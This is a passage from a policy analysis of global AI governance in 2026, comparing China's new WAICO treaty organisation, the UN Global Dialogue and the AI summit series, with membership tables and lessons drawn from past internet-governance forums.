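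WAICO is outside the UN system, although its functions include working towards convergence with the UN's process on AI. At the conference, the Chinese hosts also declared support for the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. They voiced concern about the fragmentation of AI governance, although they had founded another governance body the day before. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day take part in the Dialogue as an organisation, alongside its individual members. He expects no binding law from the UN's present efforts, but believes that if the UN did start to draft some, it would find WAICO's work hard to ignore.

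### Who signed and who stayed away

SESEC lists all 37 signatories by region and counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
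| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese science exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that these countries hold nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to 40% on current figures, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union are absent from WAICO, as is every country that has hosted or agreed to host one of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Western governments do not avoid every institution that Beijing starts. Britain, Germany and France joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank when China founded it a decade earlier, despite American misgivings. The bank offered them a share in financing and building projects, whereas WAICO offers rich countries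 little that they lack.

Hárs and Magliveras both attribute the EU's absence largely to its AI Act, the binding law it adopted in 2024. Such a law would make it awkward for the EU to align rules with governments that take another view. It does not explain the absence of Japan or Australia, however, and Hárs puts more weight on a general difference in outlook between the global North and South.

The absences within the Global South are more significant, because China meant the organization for these countries. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not signed, although they belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that also includes China, Russia and Brazil. Hárs suggests that India stayed out because Pakistan was joining and because Indian officials look to European law as a model. In South-East Asia, Singapore did not sign, nor did the Philippines, which has a long dispute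 with China in the South China Sea. Hárs was surprised that only ten African countries had signed by 18 July. The total has since risen to 13, still under a quarter of the continent's countries.

His claim that Ethiopia and Kenya "had little choice" because they owe China for large infrastructure projects is weaker. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country, but it is not on the list.

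Thailand is the oddest case. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening ceremony about using AI against online fraud and welcomed China's part in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Relations between the two countries are good, and Hárs calls Thailand's missing signature a mystery. A government can evidently value the conference, and China's help, without joining the organisation.

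### What members are offered

In his opening speech, Xi promised that over the next five years China would provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries. In the same period, it would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces the speech.

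Xi did not reserve any of this for the signatories. He offered the training to developing countries in general, and a centre run with ASEAN would presumably serve Thailand and Singapore as well. Egypt belongs to both the African Union and the Arab League. The amounts are also modest. Five thousand training places over five years is 1,000 a year, or fewer than 30 for each of the 36 signatories other than China, even if nobody else received any.

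Open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek's are available to non-members too, and China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's argument that China shares them without political conditions, unlike the United States. This may not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting its most advanced models, although heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close them. If China did impose limits, membership might become a way around them, which would make it more valuable and give Beijing more power over members.

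A benefit more specific to members is a platform to "match supply-demand" among them, which SESEC lists as one of three early priorities, alongside training and support for the UN. Most of the signatories have limited AI industries, so the platform would mainly connect governments that need AI systems with Chinese companies that sell them. Buyers could gain by seeing more offers and perhaps negotiating better terms together.

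The institute that China Policy summarises goes further and describes a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, but Magliveras mentions no such fund in his account of the agreement. According to Caixin Global (2026), Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, was still asking at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power, so he evidently did not think that signing the agreement had secured them.

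### Coordinating rules and setting them

Training places and weather warnings do not give anyone the authority to make rules. The agreement comes closest to rule-making in Article 3, where members undertake to "align and coordinate" their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to build consensus on policy. On a plain reading, each government would still have to adopt any common rule itself. The agreement covers only civilian AI.

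Magliveras goes further and suggests that WAICO could produce binding principles without a new treaty, but he cites no article that gives the Council this power. If the Council had it, two-thirds of those voting could impose rules on a member that voted against them, which would be hard to reconcile with the respect for sovereignty that China presents as one of the organisation's principles.

Influence through technical standards seems more likely. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, the communications body of the post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among the new organization's main functions. Six RCC members signed in July. Officials who train in China and then buy Chinese systems will find it convenient to write national requirements that those systems already meet, and other suppliers would then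 have to adapt. SESEC, which has a professional interest in the question because European standards bodies compete with Chinese ones, leaves open whether this structure will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese-led standards that members adopt by default.

In Shanghai, Xi went beyond technical cooperation and called for governments to align their rules and standards to form a global governance framework "at an early date". Basu (2026) had already concluded in May, in the Carnegie Endowment article *China's Pivot on Global AI*, that Beijing was moving beyond infrastructure and standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise argues that China wants to set the rules for using AI as its models catch up with American ones. These are judgements about China's aims, and other governments have so far agreed to much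 less.

### What governments, the UN and critics say

Beijing presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South. Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and complained about governments that stretch the idea of national security too far. Both remarks were plainly aimed at Washington. In the same speech, he called for AI to remain under human control and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

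Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, gave WAICO its warmest endorsement. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he believes it could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. He also offered to host its Central Asian regional office, so his government expects something concrete from it.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and spoke at the opening the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". According to Hárs, he did not explicitly endorse it. The two accounts are compatible, because "natural development" describes WAICO's origin, and the call for every nation to have a seat applies at least as well to the UN's own forum. Caixin Global reports that he praised China's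 open models and asked for affordable computing power and mutually recognised standards on testing and liability, grounded in international law. He also said that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI. His attendance gave the ceremony a standing that no other guest could have given it, but it did not commit the UN to anything.

American critics worry more about the technology that comes with WAICO than about how its Council votes. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warns of a "tech trap". He compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, which he believes trapped poor countries in debt, and expects Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure together to make them dependent. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that if Beijing's regulatory approach spreads, it would help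 Chinese exporters and raise costs for American companies.

A ministry that runs its services on one foreign supplier's cloud faces a real risk of dependence. The risk is smaller with open models, which a country can run on its own machines and keep if relations sour. The ministry would face a similar risk of dependence with the American chips and cloud services offered in New Delhi. Wong and Fedasiuk are mainly concerned about American companies. Washington has good reason to share that concern, but it is a poor reason for Zambia to stay out.

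Hárs notes that none of the public statements on WAICO he had seen discussed human rights, a gap that would affect people inside the member states. Magliveras's list of WAICO's purposes includes "human-centric", "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI but does not mention rights. Campaign groups have no seat, so the subject will come up only if a member government raises it.

### What changed since Wuzhen

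In 2014, the Wuzhen organisers gave guests a draft declaration overnight, and few agreed to sign it. In Shanghai, China asked governments to sign instead of individual guests, and invited them in advance. This gave the signatories some time to consult, though it is not public how long each had the text. They also signed under instructions, so their signatures commit their governments to considering ratification. An executive or academic who signed in Wuzhen would have represented hardly anyone.

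The hosts also separated two things they had tried to do at once in 2014. The treaty was for those willing to sign, and everyone else at the conference received a 15-point chair's statement, which China issued in its own name and nobody had to accept. The statement is much broader than the treaty. In it, the Chinese chair called on leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models and on governments to prepare for crises, and asked for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. It is more specific about these risks than the New Delhi declaration, whose hosts needed endorsements.

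The Shanghai statement is dated 17 July, the opening day of the four-day conference, but it uses the past tense for what the conference "noted", "recognized" and "called for". The 2014 draft had also declared its conference a success before it was over.

WAICO also reverses China's 2022 choice to give states no seats in the permanent Wuzhen organisation. States elect WAICO's chair and meet every year, which gives them a better chance to influence what it does. Companies and researchers have no formal place in WAICO, though they had at least that in the Wuzhen organisation.

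China's approach to WAICO also made disagreement harder to see. Guests in Wuzhen who objected had to refuse a text already in their rooms, while a government with doubts about WAICO could stay away from the ceremony without explaining why.

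## How the three AI tracks compete and what the internet cases imply

The convenors of the AI summits, the UN Dialogue and WAICO want many of the same ministers to attend. In 2027 the second Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May and the Swiss summit in Geneva on 21 June. If China keeps its usual July date, its Shanghai conference will follow within weeks. A large foreign ministry can staff all three, but a small one may have only one official who knows the subject. The lists of signatories are the best evidence on whether governments also have to choose a side.

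### Who has joined what

Any UN member can attend the Dialogue, so it has no membership to compare. India's final list of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration has 90 countries, plus the European Union and a UN agency. An early copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 of those countries, and the other three joined later. SESEC names 37 governments that signed the WAICO agreement.

| Group | Number | Countries |
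|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 19 | Brazil, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Mozambique, Myanmar, Oman, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Uzbekistan |
| WAICO only | 18 | Algeria, Belarus, Brunei, Cameroon, Dominica, Georgia, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Republic of the Congo, South Africa, Sudan, Togo, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia |
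| New Delhi only | 71 | All 27 EU members; Albania, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom; Armenia, Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Israel, Japan, Maldives, Nepal, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, United Arab Emirates; Australia, Fiji, New Zealand; Botswana, Egypt, Gambia, Mauritius, Morocco, Rwanda, Seychelles; Bolivia, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, United States |
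| Neither | 85 | The other UN members, including Argentina, Nigeria, Thailand and Türkiye |

曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua on 9 November that WAICO had 38 founding members (*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). They did not name the newcomer, so the overlap is 19 or 20.

Of the 37 WAICO signatories, 19 (51%) also endorsed India's text, close to the 17 or so expected from picking 37 UN members at random, since 47% of all members endorsed it. If governments were choosing sides, few WAICO signatories would have endorsed India's text.

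The average combines two very different groups. None of the 37 signatories was among the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) at the start of 2026, and all of those 38 except Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. Among non-OECD countries, 51% of those that signed with China endorsed the New Delhi text, against 29% of the 118 that did not sign. Outside the OECD, governments that joined one track were therefore more likely to have joined the other. These governments have mostly not acted as blocs, and ASEAN's 11 members, for example, are spread across all four rows of the table.

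Some of the 18 countries that signed only with China had local reasons for not signing in New Delhi. Pakistan was unlikely to endorse a text that India had drafted, and South Africa had signed the summit declaration in Paris a year earlier, so it was not avoiding the summit series.

This evidence is limited because endorsing India's text committed a government to nothing, whereas WAICO members will pay annual dues. A government that signed both is boycotting neither convenor, but it might still have to choose if the two made incompatible demands, which they have not done so far. A harder test would come if WAICO's members agreed on technical standards that clashed with European or American ones.

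The two lists together cover 108 countries, and 163 countries sent delegations to the UN Dialogue, so at least 50 or so of those attending had signed neither text. Many of them have a formal place only in the UN track.

### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking a matter to the body most likely to favour you. Lawyers used the phrase for litigants seeking a friendly court, and scholars of international relations apply it to governments that belong to several overlapping organisations. In 1996, for example, the United States challenged Canada's restrictions on American magazines at the World Trade Organization. Both countries also belonged to the North American Free Trade Agreement, but it exempted cultural industries.

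Governments can move a whole subject in the same way. In the 1980s, rich countries dissatisfied with the World Intellectual Property Organization took patents and copyright into trade negotiations, where they could offer market access in return for stricter rules. Helfer (2004), in *Regime Shifting*, traces how developing countries and campaigners then carried the argument into bodies that dealt with health, biodiversity and human rights. A dissatisfied coalition can also found a competing institution, as Morse and Keohane (2014) describe in *Contested Multilateralism*.

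For about ten years, ICANN's critics challenged its powers in one forum after another, first at the ITU, then at the World Summit on the Information Society and again at the ITU's Dubai conference. None of these bodies could take the root zone away from the United States. A favourable forum helps only if it has some power over the disputed issue.

China's founding of WAICO looks like the creation of a competitor. SESEC interprets it as part of a Chinese effort to build an alternative to the existing rules, and calls it a counterpart for developing countries to the OECD-attached Global Partnership on AI. Officially, China does not compete with the UN, and China Daily (2026) reported in June, a month before the signing, that a Chinese official supported the UN as the "main channel" of global AI governance. China can hold both positions because it offers training through WAICO, which it will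 host and probably largely finance, and argues about principles at the UN, where it often sides with the G77's large majority.

The American government also splits its AI diplomacy among several forums. It sent a junior official to the UN Dialogue, endorsed a summit text that contained almost no commitments, and handles chip supply through Pax Silica, which it leads.

None of the three tracks can issue a ruling, so governments gain less by choosing between them than a trade litigant gains by choosing where to bring a case. Governments mostly want training, computing power, useful wording and contact with powerful hosts, and they can get these from several tracks at once. This explains their overlapping participation better than loyalty to either side does.

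Keeping up with several forums is hardest for small states. Drezner (2009), in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, argues that overlapping institutions tend to favour powerful governments, which can afford the lawyers and diplomats to use them all and can move an issue to another one when they are losing. The small state's representative at the 2023 IGF described the same problem when she said her country could not follow discussions in many places.

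### What the internet findings predict

The eight findings from the internet forums lead to predictions about participation and acceptance, and events in 2027 will test several of them.

1. Open registration does not balance a meeting by itself. None of the AI tracks uses it for its main decisions, but the Dialogue's mix should still change with its location. Nearly every UN member has a mission in New York, so small states should find it easier to attend there than in Geneva. Campaigners from poorer countries will need American visas, and their share will probably fall.

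2. Large attendance is poor evidence of acceptance. Many more countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference in July than signed the agreement. Ratifications will be a better measure of WAICO's support than its conference attendance. According to 曹 and 孙, China was the first to ratify.

3. Access does not guarantee influence over the text. Campaigners can contribute to the 2027 Dialogue, but governments alone will agree on its "common understandings". A ban on biometric mass surveillance is the kind of demand that disappeared from the World Summit's drafts, and it will probably not get in. Wording on protecting children, which the first co-chairs already treated as common ground, has a better chance.

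4. A convenor can avoid refusal by issuing a text in its own name. The Dialogue's co-chairs and the Chinese hosts both did this in 2026. The Dialogue's new co-chairs have to find something that governments will accept, so open objections are more likely in May, above all from the United States. Those objections could mean that the text had some content.

5. People accept a text more readily if they can change it and consult others. Switzerland has consulted widely on themes, but acceptance in June will depend more on who sees a near-final draft and how early. Haste mattered little in New Delhi because the wording was so soft. Firm wording on extreme risks would send delegates back to their capitals for instructions, as the São Paulo text did with India.

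6. The goodwill of a meeting does not pass automatically to a permanent body. Thailand's prime minister praised the Shanghai conference, and his government did not sign the treaty. On this evidence, WAICO's membership will grow more slowly than the conference's guest list, and its ratifications will lag behind its signatures.

7. A UN mandate widens attendance and helps a process to last. The Dialogue should remain the best attended by countries, and governments may well renew it in September 2027 even if its first agreed text is thin. The summits depend on volunteers to host them. WAICO will have a treaty, dues and a host with its prestige at stake, which could keep it going without a UN mandate.

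8. Regular participants tolerate unequal influence, except where they see a gap between North and South. If this holds for governments, poorer countries may put up with China's weight in WAICO more easily than with a core group of summit countries that excluded Africa. The finding comes from ICANN's participants, so it is the least reliable basis for a prediction here.

### A core group, three hosts and a small staff

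Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks to keep the summits focused on the most capable systems without shutting out everyone else. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and countries would qualify through criteria such as technical capability, authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. They suggested 15 countries and the EU: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest, with more guests and an agenda set by the host. Governments that wanted a political declaration would concentrate on Track 1.

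All 16 suggested members endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but only one of them, China, has signed the WAICO agreement. Seven of the 16 are European, and none is African or Latin American. The memo acknowledges that a select membership could seem elitist and proposes that participants review the criteria periodically.

NETmundial shows the danger of a select group. Its Brazilian hosts left Russia and Cuba off the high-level committee, and both later objected to the result. India objected too, despite having a seat, so membership doesn't guarantee acceptance. Including China is therefore sensible but may not be enough. Published criteria would help only if a country such as Brazil or Kenya, both of which attended the Bletchley summit, could see how to qualify and who would judge its case.

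For continuity, the previous, current and next hosts would plan together, as three successive presidencies of the Council of the EU do through a shared 18-month programme. Countries would bid to host, and the core group would choose two years ahead, rotating among regions where possible. Today the three hosts would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. None of them has the computing power or leading companies of the United States or China, which might make it easier for them to agree on an agenda but harder to get results from the countries that matter most.

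The proposal also leaves unresolved a conflict between the core group's committee, which would set the agenda on advanced AI, and each host, which would keep final authority over its summit's results. India could have accepted a shared programme on severe risks and still produced a declaration without the word "risk". Joint planning would not have steadied attendance either. The IGF's mix of participants changed sharply between Riyadh and Lillestrøm, even though its mandate and advisory group stayed the same.

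Velasco and colleagues recommended one summit a year, with an interim meeting of ministers and specialists, to keep up the pressure on companies. But the gap between summits has grown. It was between six and seven months before Seoul, almost nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. A company that promises to publish something by the next summit now has much more time to do it, and the promise may be forgotten in the meantime.

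The last element is a small staff that stays on between summits and works with the host's team. The memo suggests expanding it only as participants find they need it. The internet cases support this caution. The IGF's secretariat has kept an annual meeting going for twenty years on modest and uncertain funding. The founders of the NETmundial Initiative, by contrast, gave themselves permanent seats before other groups had agreed what the body was for.

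Summit staff could start by recording what companies and governments had promised and what they had published since. No neutral body did this after the Seoul summit, so Google and its parliamentary critics could only contradict each other. Even this record might become contentious, because companies would dispute unfavourable entries. Where the staff is based also matters. The OECD might be a natural home, but China is not a member.

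### Chinese proposals

Five of the memo's 30 authors worked for organisations based in mainland China. One of them, Zeng Yi, later led a study for the World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar concern that too many separate efforts have fragmented AI governance. It proposes an inclusive framework centred on the United Nations and guided by multilateralism, with clear responsibilities for each party and real authority.

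The proposals differ on who would decide. The memo leaves decisions about the most advanced systems mainly to the countries that have them. In the memo, the UN is a place for wider discussion, and the summits should coordinate with it. Zeng and colleagues put the universal body first. One person can support both ideas, and the memo states that not all its authors agreed with every recommendation.

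The internet cases partly support each proposal. The UN produced texts that governments still cite after twenty years, but the United States kept its authority over the internet's root zone until it chose to give it up. A UN framework with real authority over AI would need the consent of the United States, which rejects the idea. A core group could move faster, but other countries would have little reason to respect its decisions unless they had helped shape them.

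WAICO follows neither proposal. It lies outside the UN, and of the suggested core members only China has signed. According to 曹 and 孙, a foreign ministry spokesman said that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. It therefore competes much more with the access and skills agenda that India promoted than with Track 1. If the summits narrowed their main work to advanced AI, they would compete less with China for governments' attention, but they would also leave China freer to become the main provider of help to poorer countries, which Washington wants to avoid.

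### Where the internet analogy fails

The internet connects separately owned networks, and a rule that their operators reject is hard to apply. Advanced AI is much more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules for the most advanced models could focus on five to ten companies. He notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each item on the control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The UN panel's estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers is consistent with this concentration. Belfield, who also co-wrote the memo, assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power.

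Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies and countries, which weakens the case for seeking everyone's agreement first. If ten companies and two governments accepted a limit on dangerous training runs, it could take effect before most countries had taken a position on it. But once a developer releases a model openly, people can run it in many countries, and their governments would have to help enforce any rule on its use. Governments outside the agreement would also bear the consequences of an accident.

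Belfield proposes that an international agency check national rules on advanced AI, and that countries without certified rules be barred from importing the best chips. No convenor of an internet forum could apply this kind of pressure. The import ban could bring in governments that did not regard the system as legitimate, so wide participation would be even weaker evidence of acceptance than it was at the World Summit. The ban would also be hard to combine with a core group that included China. Zeng and colleagues criticise export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum measures that leave less room for cooperation.

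Security makes agreement even harder. The UN Dialogue and WAICO cover only civilian AI, although the same models can also serve military purposes. The closest parallel is NETmundial, which was convened because of surveillance, yet the United States had wording on surveillance removed. Governments may also refuse to circulate drafts or test results that reveal what their systems can do.

AI has no equivalent of ICANN, which changes what happens when talks fail. After the Tunis summit, ICANN went on coordinating names and addresses, so governments could accept an IGF that decided nothing. If the AI talks fail, company policies, national laws and cooperation between government testing institutes will remain. Some of that work is useful, but no single body is responsible for keeping the most advanced systems safe. People may therefore lose patience with an indecisive AI forum sooner than they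 did with the IGF.

The findings on attendance and on texts issued in a convenor's name are least affected by these differences, because they depend on what people commit to when they attend a meeting or sign a text. The finding on open registration also holds, but it matters less when only a few invited governments and companies make the decisions. Time to consult probably matters more as the stakes rise, if governments are willing to share a draft at all.

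Other lessons from the internet cases need changing before they apply to AI. Access may still give campaigners little influence, but leading companies are in a stronger position because they control the technology governments want to regulate, and they made the most important promises at Seoul. A UN mandate can still bring delegations from most of the world, but broad participation has less practical value if the United States stays out of the agreement. The failure of the NETmundial Initiative is only a warning about permanent bodies, because WAICO, unlike the Initiative, has states as members. The survey result on inequality is the least applicable to AI, because ICANN's participants could judge ICANN by a service that worked.

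### What each convenor would have to give up

Breadth is the number of governments that accept a result, and depth is how much they agree to do. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argued that organisations can reach deeper cooperation if they start with the most committed states and admit others later. The summit series started with a small group, but later hosts brought others in under new, softer texts instead of asking them to accept the original aims.

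Switzerland could ease the trade-off by separating the texts. A broad declaration could keep most of the New Delhi endorsers, while a smaller group of governments and companies signed specific commitments on severe risks with a deadline before the 2028 summit. Bletchley and Seoul both worked roughly this way. The Swiss government would no longer have one long list of signatories to present as a success, and journalists would ask why the United States or China was missing from the second text. Firm wording in the main declaration would risk losing the American signature, but soft wording would disappoint the Swiss members of parliament who want action on extreme risks.

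The UN's co-chairs cannot reduce the Dialogue's breadth, since it is open to every member state. They could gain some depth by letting a few governments dissociate themselves from parts of the text, instead of weakening it until nobody objects. That would put disagreement on the public record just before governments review the Dialogue's future. Showing the near-final text to companies and campaigners would also give governments less privacy to bargain. The São Paulo guidelines already ask for that step, and it would address a complaint that recurred across the internet forums.

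China has forfeited the membership of most rich countries for now, whether or not it meant to. To attract India, Singapore or an EU member, it would have to surrender some control over an organisation it founded. It could publish drafts of common standards, support a limit on its own voluntary contributions and admit universities and campaign groups as observers. If the Council sought deeper cooperation by pressing members to adopt standards that suited Chinese suppliers, those that joined for training might leave. If the leadership is still open, appointing a first head from outside China would reduce Beijing's influence over the secretariat, but would give hesitant governments a better reason to join than another invitation.
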